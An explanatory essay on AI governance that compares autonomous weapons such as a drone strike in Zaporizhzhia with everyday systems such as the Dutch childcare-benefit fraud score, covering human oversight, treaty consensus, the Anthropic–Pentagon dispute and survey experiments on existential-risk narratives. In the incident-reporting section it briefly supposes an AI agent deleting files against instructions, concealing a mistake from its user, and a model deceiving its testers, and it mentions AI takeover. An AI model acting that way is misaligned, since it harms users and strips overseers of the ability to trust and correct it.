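# Governing everyday AI as well as autonomous weapons: human oversight and international agreement

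## What the debate is about: autonomous weapons, everyday AI and human oversight

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and internal rules that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). For about a decade, international efforts dealt mostly with weapons that can select their own targets. During the same period, welfare agencies, banks, hospitals, employers and courts began using AI for more ordinary work, such as deciding who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or bail. People now disagree about which of these uses the rules should cover, how many countries must agree on them, and how much of each decision must be left to a human.

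On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes how Ukrainian investigators think the drones worked. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and it uses stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near the target, software trained to recognise certain objects, such as propane tanks, selects one to hit. The investigators infer this partly from the wreckage, which held a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars but no antenna for steering the drone remotely. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a drone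 of this type. The evidence comes from one side in a war, although reporters did photograph the minicomputers in two such drones. The Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

In the Netherlands the tax authority used an algorithm to score people who claimed childcare benefit by their risk of fraud. When the score marked someone as a risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand, but the system gave that civil servant no reason for the score, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The algorithm also flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), an article on the findings of a parliamentary commission, puts the number of parents whom the authority wrongly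 accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. It ordered them to repay thousands of euros. (That total takes in everyone wrongly accused, however the authority came to suspect them.)

If the investigators are right, nobody approved the final choice of target in Zaporizhzhia. In the Netherlands, people were harmed even though someone had to look at each flagged case.

### Weapons, decision support and agents

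An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners and journalists call it a "killer robot". Diplomats most often use a similar definition, though they have never formally agreed on it. In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin recounts how the chair of an intergovernmental expert group proposed similar wording in 2023. China objected that the language was unclear, and Russia objected that the group had not discussed it enough.

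Which weapons count as autonomous depends largely on what "selects" means. The operator in the Zaporizhzhia case had already chosen the petrol station, so one could say that a person selected the target and the software only aimed. Kaspersen, in *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race*, distinguishes a system with a narrow task, such as destroying armoured vehicles in a given area, from one with discretion to interpret a mission like "win the war", and complains that the debate often treats them as the same. People also disagree about whether the definition should depend on the quality of human control. Jones (2020), in *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a statement by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that works without *meaningful* human control, and excludes systems that shoot down incoming missiles because their targets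 are not people. A missile-defence system that fires by itself would seem to count under the plainer definition.

A decision-support system is software that recommends, scores or ranks, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Dutch fraud score is one example. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes risk-profiling systems as tools that inform a human decision, often by selecting cases for a person to review. Similarly, in some breast-cancer screening, software marks likely abnormalities on a mammogram and a radiologist, who also knows the patient's history, decides on further tests.

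Decision support can be military as well as civilian. For example, software can propose targets to an officer, who then orders or refuses the strike. Jones counts support for human decisions among the acceptable military uses of AI. The distinction between weapons and everyday AI (civilian uses already in operation) is therefore not the same as the distinction between machines that act and machines that advise.

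AI agents blur that second line further. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system, with little human input between steps. Most run on large language models, the same kind of program that powers chatbots. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone who checks a risk score has one output to judge, whereas someone who supervises an agent faces a stream of intermediate actions that arrives faster than anyone can properly read it. Some of those actions, such as deleting a file or moving money, are hard to undo. Agents commonly stop to ask for approval, usually from the person who wanted the task done.

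### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described with three terms, which *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, applied to robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and uses force by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input.

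Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, extend the distinction to AI in general and supply a test for it, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the process carries on, but the person could have changed or stopped it, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch". A self-driving car illustrates all three positions:

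- The car waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which puts the driver in the loop.
- It picks its own route around traffic, which the driver can overrule, so for routing the driver is on the loop.
- It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, and for that moment the driver is out of the loop. (Baum and Laux add that a person who can adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand still has a form of control in advance.)

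One driver in one car thus occupies every position at once, so the question "is there a human in the loop?" can only be answered for a specific decision. In Zaporizhzhia, a person was in the loop for launching the drone and choosing the petrol station, but not for choosing the object within it. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it back.

The Dutch case exposes a disagreement about what it means for a human to be in the loop. Baum and Laux count a human as in the loop if their sign-off is compulsory, however routine it has become, so by their definition the civil servant was in the loop. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours such weapons but warns that a human who merely rubber-stamps an attack provides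 no effective oversight. If the same standard were applied to welfare, the Dutch civil servant might be out of the loop.

Baum and Laux's usage is more practical for weighing evidence. It separates a person's position from whether that person has the information, ability and authority to do any good there, which researchers can then study. If "in the loop" already meant "in effective control", the claim that a human in the loop prevents harm would be true by definition, so nobody could test it.

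Human oversight is the general term for people monitoring, correcting, overriding or stopping an AI system from any of these positions. The European Union's AI Act requires it for sensitive uses. The corresponding phrase in weapons diplomacy is "meaningful human control", which refers to real and not just formal control over a use of force, though Jones concedes that people still disagree about what "meaningful" means.

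The idea of the loop comes from control engineering. A control loop measures something, compares it with a goal, acts to close the gap and measures again. A thermostat does this unaided. A pilot who holds altitude by watching the altimeter and moving the controls is literally part of the loop. As autopilots took over that work, pilots spent more time monitoring and less time flying, and researchers began to ask how well people monitor. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues restate for AI agents: the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and grasp of the situation decay, so the operator is least ready when the system needs help.

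Around 2012 the phrase "human in the loop" became standard in arguments about weapons, where the human's role was less to catch errors than to authorise the killing. In machine learning, the human may be an annotator who labels examples that a learning program repeatedly selects because its predictions for them are least certain. The annotator helps train the system but does not authorise its actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent now has all these roles, because the user has to prevent accidents like a pilot and authorise actions like a commander, while the record of those choices may be used to train the next model. A minister or company that promises "a human in the loop" could therefore mean any of these roles.

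### How killer robots came to stand for AI

Human Rights Watch (2012) announced *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012 and called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. It said such weapons did not yet exist, though some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

The laws of war require fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Human Rights Watch argued that this takes human judgement, for instance to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker. It also argued that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting, and that leaders who risked no troops might go to war more readily. If a robot killed unlawfully, it added, holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be hard and arguably unfair, and punishing the robot would be pointless. Defenders of the technology answered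 that a machine does not kill out of fear or anger. Kaspersen reports that some went further, arguing that if an algorithm ever distinguished civilians from combatants better than the best soldiers, the humanitarian choice would be to use the algorithm.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched on 23 April 2013, according to Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of “killer robots”* (2013). That month, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published a review of the US government's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, one of several early reports listed in Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019). A post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva credited *Losing Humanity* with clarifying the issue. Until then, people had confused their worries about autonomous weapons with their worries about remote-controlled drones, and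 the distinction between having a human in, on and out of the loop separated the two.

The reasons this image came to represent AI danger in general are partly inferred. One is that from 2014 governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty on especially harmful arms, while fraud scores and hiring software had no comparable forum. Boulanin writes that for a decade the international policy community looked at AI and security almost exclusively in terms of autonomous weapons. Popular culture had also made the image familiar. Kaspersen's essay on military AI opens with *The Matrix* and mentions HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*, although she then urges strategies that look beyond "headline technologies" such as killer robots to AI's other effects, including those on unemployment and inequality.

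Campaigners also gave a reason of principle. Jones argues that if the world accepts that a machine may decide to kill, it becomes difficult to insist on human responsibility when courts and hospitals start using AI. Boulanin says the diplomatic debate widened in 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI and governments met at new summits on military AI and on the safety of advanced civilian systems.

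### Consensus, binding and non-binding

"International consensus" has two meanings that are easily confused. In ordinary speech it means broad agreement. Jones uses it this way to describe the many sets of AI principles published by companies, governments and professional bodies. A survey from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found these principles converging on eight themes, including human control. In diplomacy, consensus means that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The weapons convention follows this rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the convention's November 2026 conference ended with an agreement to hold two more years of talks, but no commitment to binding rules.

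A consensus rule can block a decision that most states support. In November 2023, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to approve a resolution on autonomous weapons. Under a consensus rule, any one of the five opponents, which included Russia and India, could have stopped it.

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it, unlike declarations, principles and codes of conduct. The difference is smaller in practice, since a treaty does not bind states that stay out, and some treaties have no means of enforcement. Jones names the Biological Weapons Convention as one that did good without any means of enforcement. Kaspersen reports a case for softer tools, including industry standards, certification and insurance, because technology moves faster than law and crosses borders where law stops. She accepts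 that these tools are hard to enforce and that serious harms will still call for law. One country's rules may achieve little alone. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Zaporizhzhia drone's Nvidia minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

Three claims recur in this debate, often together: that governance should cover everyday uses of AI as well as weapons, that it needs international consensus, and that a human should stay in the loop. A person can accept one without another, for example by wanting strict national rules on welfare algorithms but seeing no need for a treaty. The claims are still connected, because human oversight is one of the easiest things for governments to agree on, and that agreement achieves little if the overseers cannot catch mistakes.

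Whether everyday uses of AI deserve priority depends partly on how one weighs many moderate harms against fewer deaths, which no experiment will settle. Surveys can establish what people fear and want governed, which matters for legitimacy but is a poor guide to how large a danger is. Investigations such as those into the Dutch scandal reconstruct how a particular system failed, but because they start from known disasters, they cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

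Legal texts specify what a human overseer must be able to do, but whether overseers manage it is an empirical question. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants AI advice known to be wrong and count how often they accept it, though the participants usually have little at stake. In field studies, researchers observe real judges, doctors and caseworkers, but the right answer is often unknown, and it is harder to separate the software's effect from that of whatever else changed at the same time.

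International declarations show what governments will endorse when they have little to lose. Negotiations over binding rules reveal more, because a state has to say which duties it refuses, although the reasons it gives are not always its real ones.

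## Arguments for regulating everyday AI first, and the replies

The case for regulating everyday AI first rests on four premises, though the people who make it seldom spell them out:

1. AI systems in ordinary use already harm many people.
2. Researchers and journalists have documented those harms, and courts and regulators can remedy them with tools they already have, such as discrimination and consumer law.
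3. Politicians and the public can attend to only a few AI problems at once.
4. Talk of killer robots uses up much of that attention.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the four premises. Someone could accept all of them and still think autonomous weapons are the worse problem and deserve the attention they get. The argument also needs an unstated fifth premise, that an hour of a legislature's time prevents more harm when spent on welfare or hiring software than on weapons. Most of the replies are objections to this premise.

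Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. A woman who suspects that a hiring program rejected her because of her ethnicity can sue under discrimination law, but she first has to find out that a program was involved and how it scored her. In the Dutch benefit case, even the civil servants could not see the reason for a score. Existing law may need new disclosure duties before people can use it in the way the argument assumes.

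### From Elon Musk to "normal technology"

The complaint that existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms is older than today's chatbots. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote of "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the line as typical of critics of existential-risk research. The complaint became a stock reply in July 2017, when Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late. Critics answered that AI was already causing more ordinary problems, such as biased predictions. In August Musk also signed an open letter asking the UN to act on autonomous weapons, which made it easy to treat his two warnings as one.

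A February 2018 Quartz article is a good example of the reply. It describes a public debate in New York where the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson showed a video of robot dogs opening a door and asked the assembled experts about the plot of *I, Robot*. The writer objected that fears of Skynet, the rebellious computer in the *Terminator* films, distracted people from existing uses of algorithms. Judges were using them to predict whether a person would reoffend, and police were using them to predict where crimes would happen.

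In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to about 35% of darker-skinned women. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini stated premises 3 and 4 explicitly when she argued that people who rank hypothetical existential harms above existing harms draw money and legislators' attention away from the latter.

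In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies' talk of extinction misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from products already on sale. The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft through management software. They note that in 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That summer AI companies gave President Biden voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender call toothless.

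The events of 2023 fit that explanation, but they do not show that regulators would have done more about wage theft or false arrests if nobody had mentioned extinction. Part of the article is also out of date. Hanna and Bender deny that language models can reason, and they dismiss as untestable OpenAI's claim that its models solve problems absent from their training data. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, which makes it harder to share their confidence that the larger dangers are imaginary. The harms they list are still real, because a false face match can put an innocent person in jail whether or not the software can reason.

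Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar position through forecasting. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were not seen as a separate species. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. The prediction depends on distinguishing the invention of new methods from product development and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt products and adapt to them. In slides based on the essay and sharing its title, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since one cannot tell from a model's test score whether a product built on it is useful. If diffusion is slow, governments have time to write rules for particular uses. The essay therefore recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock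 and recover.

The essay helps the everyday-first argument only indirectly, by making one competing priority look less urgent. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the essay's reasoning does not extend to laws against current harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, so it neither supports nor opposes them. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so they leave open whether regulating weapons should wait.

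Survey experiments have since tested premise 4, which is an empirical claim, and official documents offer another check. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from thirteen countries. When these documents mention risk, they overwhelmingly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Risks from very advanced AI hardly appear. Economic development is the main competitor for attention in these countries, and every government in the sample emphasises it. Iluobe and Selvan coded the documents by hand, and what a government says publicly may differ from what it does. Still, the finding suggests that premise 4 describes some countries much better than others.

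### Autonomous weapons and AI takeover

"Killer robots" can refer to autonomous weapons or to an AI takeover. Autonomous weapons exist, and Russia apparently used one in Zaporizhzhia. An AI takeover, in which systems far more capable than people pursue their own goals and humans lose control, has not happened, and researchers dispute whether it could.

The criticism that killer robots are a fantasy applies, at most, to fears that AI will cause human extinction. Hanna and Bender's article is about extinction and does not discuss autonomous weapons, so it is not an argument for neglecting weapons treaties. Academic writers usually class extinction as a long-term issue, but Prunkl and Whittlestone found that they list autonomous weapons among "near-term" issues, next to privacy, algorithmic bias and self-driving car accidents. Anyone who wants to put present harms before future ones therefore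 has a reason to regulate weapons now.

In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and recommends the protections that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long sought, because the campaign addresses deadly uses of AI without assuming that sentient machines will destroy humankind. The unequal error rates she measured in face recognition are another reason for a ban. A weapon that relied on the technology could show the same disparities on a battlefield, where a person it misidentified would have no chance to appeal.

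### Reasons not to put weapons second

The argument for regulating weapons quickly is that limits are easiest to agree before armies have bought autonomous weapons in bulk and planned around them. After that, a government will hesitate to give up its weapons first, because it cannot make its neighbours give up theirs. By contrast, a government that regrets a welfare algorithm can switch it off whatever its neighbours do. The chance to agree limits on weapons early may already be passing, given how little the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone cost.

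Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, add that governments have often acted on a dangerous technology only after people came to fear the worst, citing nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. If they are right, dramatic talk about killer robots is useful because it raises support that a drier subject could not. But their examples are all successes, and fear can also push states away from restraint. Kritski and Almeida also note that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage.

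Severity is a separate matter from timing. One can grant that everyday AI harms far more people and still deny that the number harmed decides priority. The parents whom the Dutch tax authority wronged could at least claim compensation, unlike the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia. The usual way to weigh rare disasters is to multiply probability by scale, so a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills a million people has the same expected toll as a steady harm that kills a thousand people a year. This calculation requires a reliable probability, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate one. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a related objection when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. His comparison has little force against autonomous weapons, which are already in use.

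Conn (2025), in *The Role of "Everyone Else" in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, objects that most international discussions of AI governance exclude military uses, either explicitly or by never mentioning them, and so leave out the deadliest applications and those most likely to violate fundamental rights. She also thinks civilians would gain from including the armed forces, because soldiers' lives depend on reliable equipment and militaries usually test new systems more rigorously than companies do. Conn has led work on military AI standards, so she knows the area and has a stake in it. She concedes that in wartime, when a failure would matter most, armies may deploy weapons too quickly and without proper testing.

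People who expect AI to keep improving fast have a different objection to Premise 2. They argue that regulators who act only on documented harm will always be regulating the previous generation of systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the best-known advocate of acting earlier. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may pick the wrong rules, while one that waits for proof may be unprepared. Iluobe and Selvan, who draw on Bengio's earlier work, give the concentration of power in a few states or companies as an example of a risk that is hard to reverse once it emerges. Companies that hold such power could by then influence the rules.

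This disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI spreads. A 2026 reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay primarily to people wanting it to be true. Even if that is so, the essay could still be right about diffusion. A better objection is that slow diffusion protects society only from dangers that need many users. Hospitals may take a decade to adopt a system that one criminal group can misuse in its first week. But slow adoption does give regulators time to deal with hiring software and benefit scores, and the argument for regulating everyday AI first is well supported in those cases.

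### Taking "near-term" and "long-term" apart

Some researchers think the choice itself is badly posed. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four questions, each of which allows a range of answers:

- **Capabilities:** does the concern involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come soon or far in the future?
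- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- **Extremity:** how large is the harm at its worst?

Applied to the three subjects that the priority argument runs together, the questions give different patterns.

| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud scores | Current, often simple | Immediate, with debts and distrust that can last | Well documented | Serious for each family, across many families |
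| Autonomous weapons | Current and improving | Immediate, with a possible arms race later | A few reported cases; wider effects uncertain | Deaths, possibly a wider war |
| AI takeover | Much more advanced | Uncertain date, permanent effects | Disputed | Human extinction at worst |

Weapons are in the same category as welfare scores on capabilities but closer to AI takeover on extremity, so each side of the debate can claim them as its own concern. The scheme also reveals a neglected combination, the long-term effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could make inequality permanent. If so, someone who cares only about the distant future would have a reason to study welfare scores.

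They also show how the two labels lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. The actual dispute was over whether work on the problem today would be important and useful. Some disagreements remain after this kind of clarification because they concern values. Someone who thinks society should help the worst-off first will probably still prioritize welfare algorithms, even if they agree with Bostrom on every fact.

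### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that such people could cooperate anyway. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means that people agree on a rule or decision without reconciling their deeper reasons for it. This approach suits urgent practical problems when people are unlikely to resolve the underlying dispute soon. Their main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

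Stix and Maas cite historical cases as evidence that disputes among experts can weaken their influence on policy. In 2003 two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, fell out in public. The dispute created a lasting caricature of the field, which Stix and Maas think cost it political influence. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to shared policy goals and helped lay the groundwork for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are too few to separate the effect of unity from other differences, including the superpowers' own interest in a treaty. Stix and Maas also name the regulation of military AI as an area where people with near-term and long-term concerns already work together.

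Incident reporting also suits the method, though it is not among their examples. A law could require companies and public bodies to report serious AI failures to a regulator, which would publish them in a searchable register. People concerned with everyday harms would support it because victims usually see only their own case. Each Dutch parent received a demand for money, and a register might have revealed the pattern across thousands of families sooner. People concerned with advanced AI would support it because it would record near misses. An AI agent that deletes files against its instructions, or conceals a mistake from its user, may do little damage today, but the same behaviour in a more capable system with access to a power grid could do a great deal. The register would also serve Narayanan and Kapoor's aim of reducing uncertainty by helping to show whose forecast was right.

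The agreement would be harder to maintain once someone had to define an incident. A law that covered only malfunctions could miss a discriminatory benefit score, because the score may be working as its designers intended. If the law covered only injuries, it would also miss a model that tries to deceive its testers in a laboratory, where it has harmed nobody. The drafters could include both kinds of case, but this would bring more reports and more opposition from industry. They would also have to decide whether armies must report, and to whom.

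Stix and Maas anticipate this problem. An agreement reached without settling the reasons for it can break down without warning when a new case arises, and it may cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. They are most worried about agreements on vague principles. Anyone can sign a pledge to "ensure responsible AI development" without changing anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests commits its supporters to something specific.

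### When one model serves both: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Regulating everyday AI first is harder because general-purpose models, unlike a welfare score or a guided missile, have both civilian and military uses. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that US defence and intelligence agencies used its chatbot Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Conn adds that many military uses, such as payroll and logistics, are the same as civilian ones. A rule that exempted everything military would therefore exempt ordinary office software used by the military, while a rule for all general-purpose models would also apply to models used in war planning.

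Anthropic tried to set limits by use instead. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and later insisted that these exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no say in military operations. Its objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than that of campaigners. Amodei wrote that partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, were vital to the defence of democracy and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to America's own defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. The limits also did not cover decision support. Amodei said in June that if the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, this would not have breached them.

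The surveillance exception concerns a use of AI that falls between the two categories in the usual debate, everyday AI and autonomous weapons. As Amodei explained, US agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. The data come from everyday commerce and the targets are civilians, but the customer in this case was the defence department. Neither a law on everyday AI that exempted the military nor a treaty on weapons would cover this use.

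The Pentagon objected to any limits imposed by a company. According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with the technology, so "lawful" permitted too much. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that the company also said the department's latest contract wording had made almost no progress on either exception.

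In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because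 the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon stopped using Claude. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of BBC reporting, explains that the removal missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, a data platform where it sorted and analysed intelligence. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own product, so the department could turn to other suppliers, and it expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

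## Experiments and surveys on what people worry about and want governed

The case for regulating everyday AI before more dramatic dangers assumes that attention is scarce and that the dramatic dangers take too much of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested on 10,800 people whether reading that AI might destroy humanity makes people care less about the harm it already does.

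### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, along with the opening text of each article. Other groups read five headlines about either AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

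Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this wording mixed up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June study used all three questions.

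In June, participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential disasters than immediate harms, and rated the disasters as less likely, but gave the two about the same score for impact. Taken literally, this would mean that misinformation or job losses have as much impact as a catastrophe for the whole species, so participants were probably not using the ten-point scale to compare the size of the impacts.

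The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the change in those ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

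| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only statistically significant one is a rise. The seventh, the May result for impact, is a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed significance. The fall did not recur in June. The June estimate and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's among those participants. But the June study had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, whereas in May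 each person rated one randomly drawn statement of each kind. The May fall may have been due to chance or depended on one of these differences.

### What the experiments leave open

A participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a legislative committee with limited time has to choose which to address. The February and May studies also included a ranking task, which is closer to that choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

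The control group also does not reflect real life well, because its members read nothing. The experiments therefore compare a story about extinction with no story at all. Critics such as Hanna and Bender fear that a story about extinction takes the place of one about wrongful arrests. Readers would then miss a story that could have worried them, even if the extinction story had little effect on their other opinions. The headlines were about threats to humanity's existence, so the experiments also did not test whether news about autonomous weapons reduces concern about welfare or hiring software.

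In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, went further and took the study to show that the distraction claim is untrue. The evidence supports Hoes's more modest conclusion. It counts against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about bias, but anyone who still believes that long-term risks distract from present ones would need to point to a different mechanism, such as what editors choose to cover or how legislators spend their time.

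Extinction may not even compete especially well with other risks for public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around it have failed to mobilise people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives. They argue that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on the public to check this. They study what moves people to demand AI regulation and do not address which regulation would result.

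### Official agendas and money

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that speculative catastrophes distracted governments from the present harms of foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as those behind chatbots. They say two influential initiatives, the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on such catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety, while researchers were documenting discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers. They call this difference a "visibility gap".

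They measured only the academic side of this gap. They collected 167 academic papers on the risks and harms of these models and sorted the contents into 14 categories, according to whether the harm falls on individuals, society or the natural world. A substantial group of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. But they did not code the summit's programme or the G7's texts in the same way, so the claim about official agendas rests on their reading of those events. The number of papers on a harm is also a poor measure of its size, since researchers study what they can get data on. For example, it is easier to test a language model for stereotypes than to trace its effect on a country's politics, which takes years.

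The summit's programme partly supports them. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said in advance that they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or job losses, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. That could be neglect or a sensible division of labour, depending on whether anyone else dealt with those problems.

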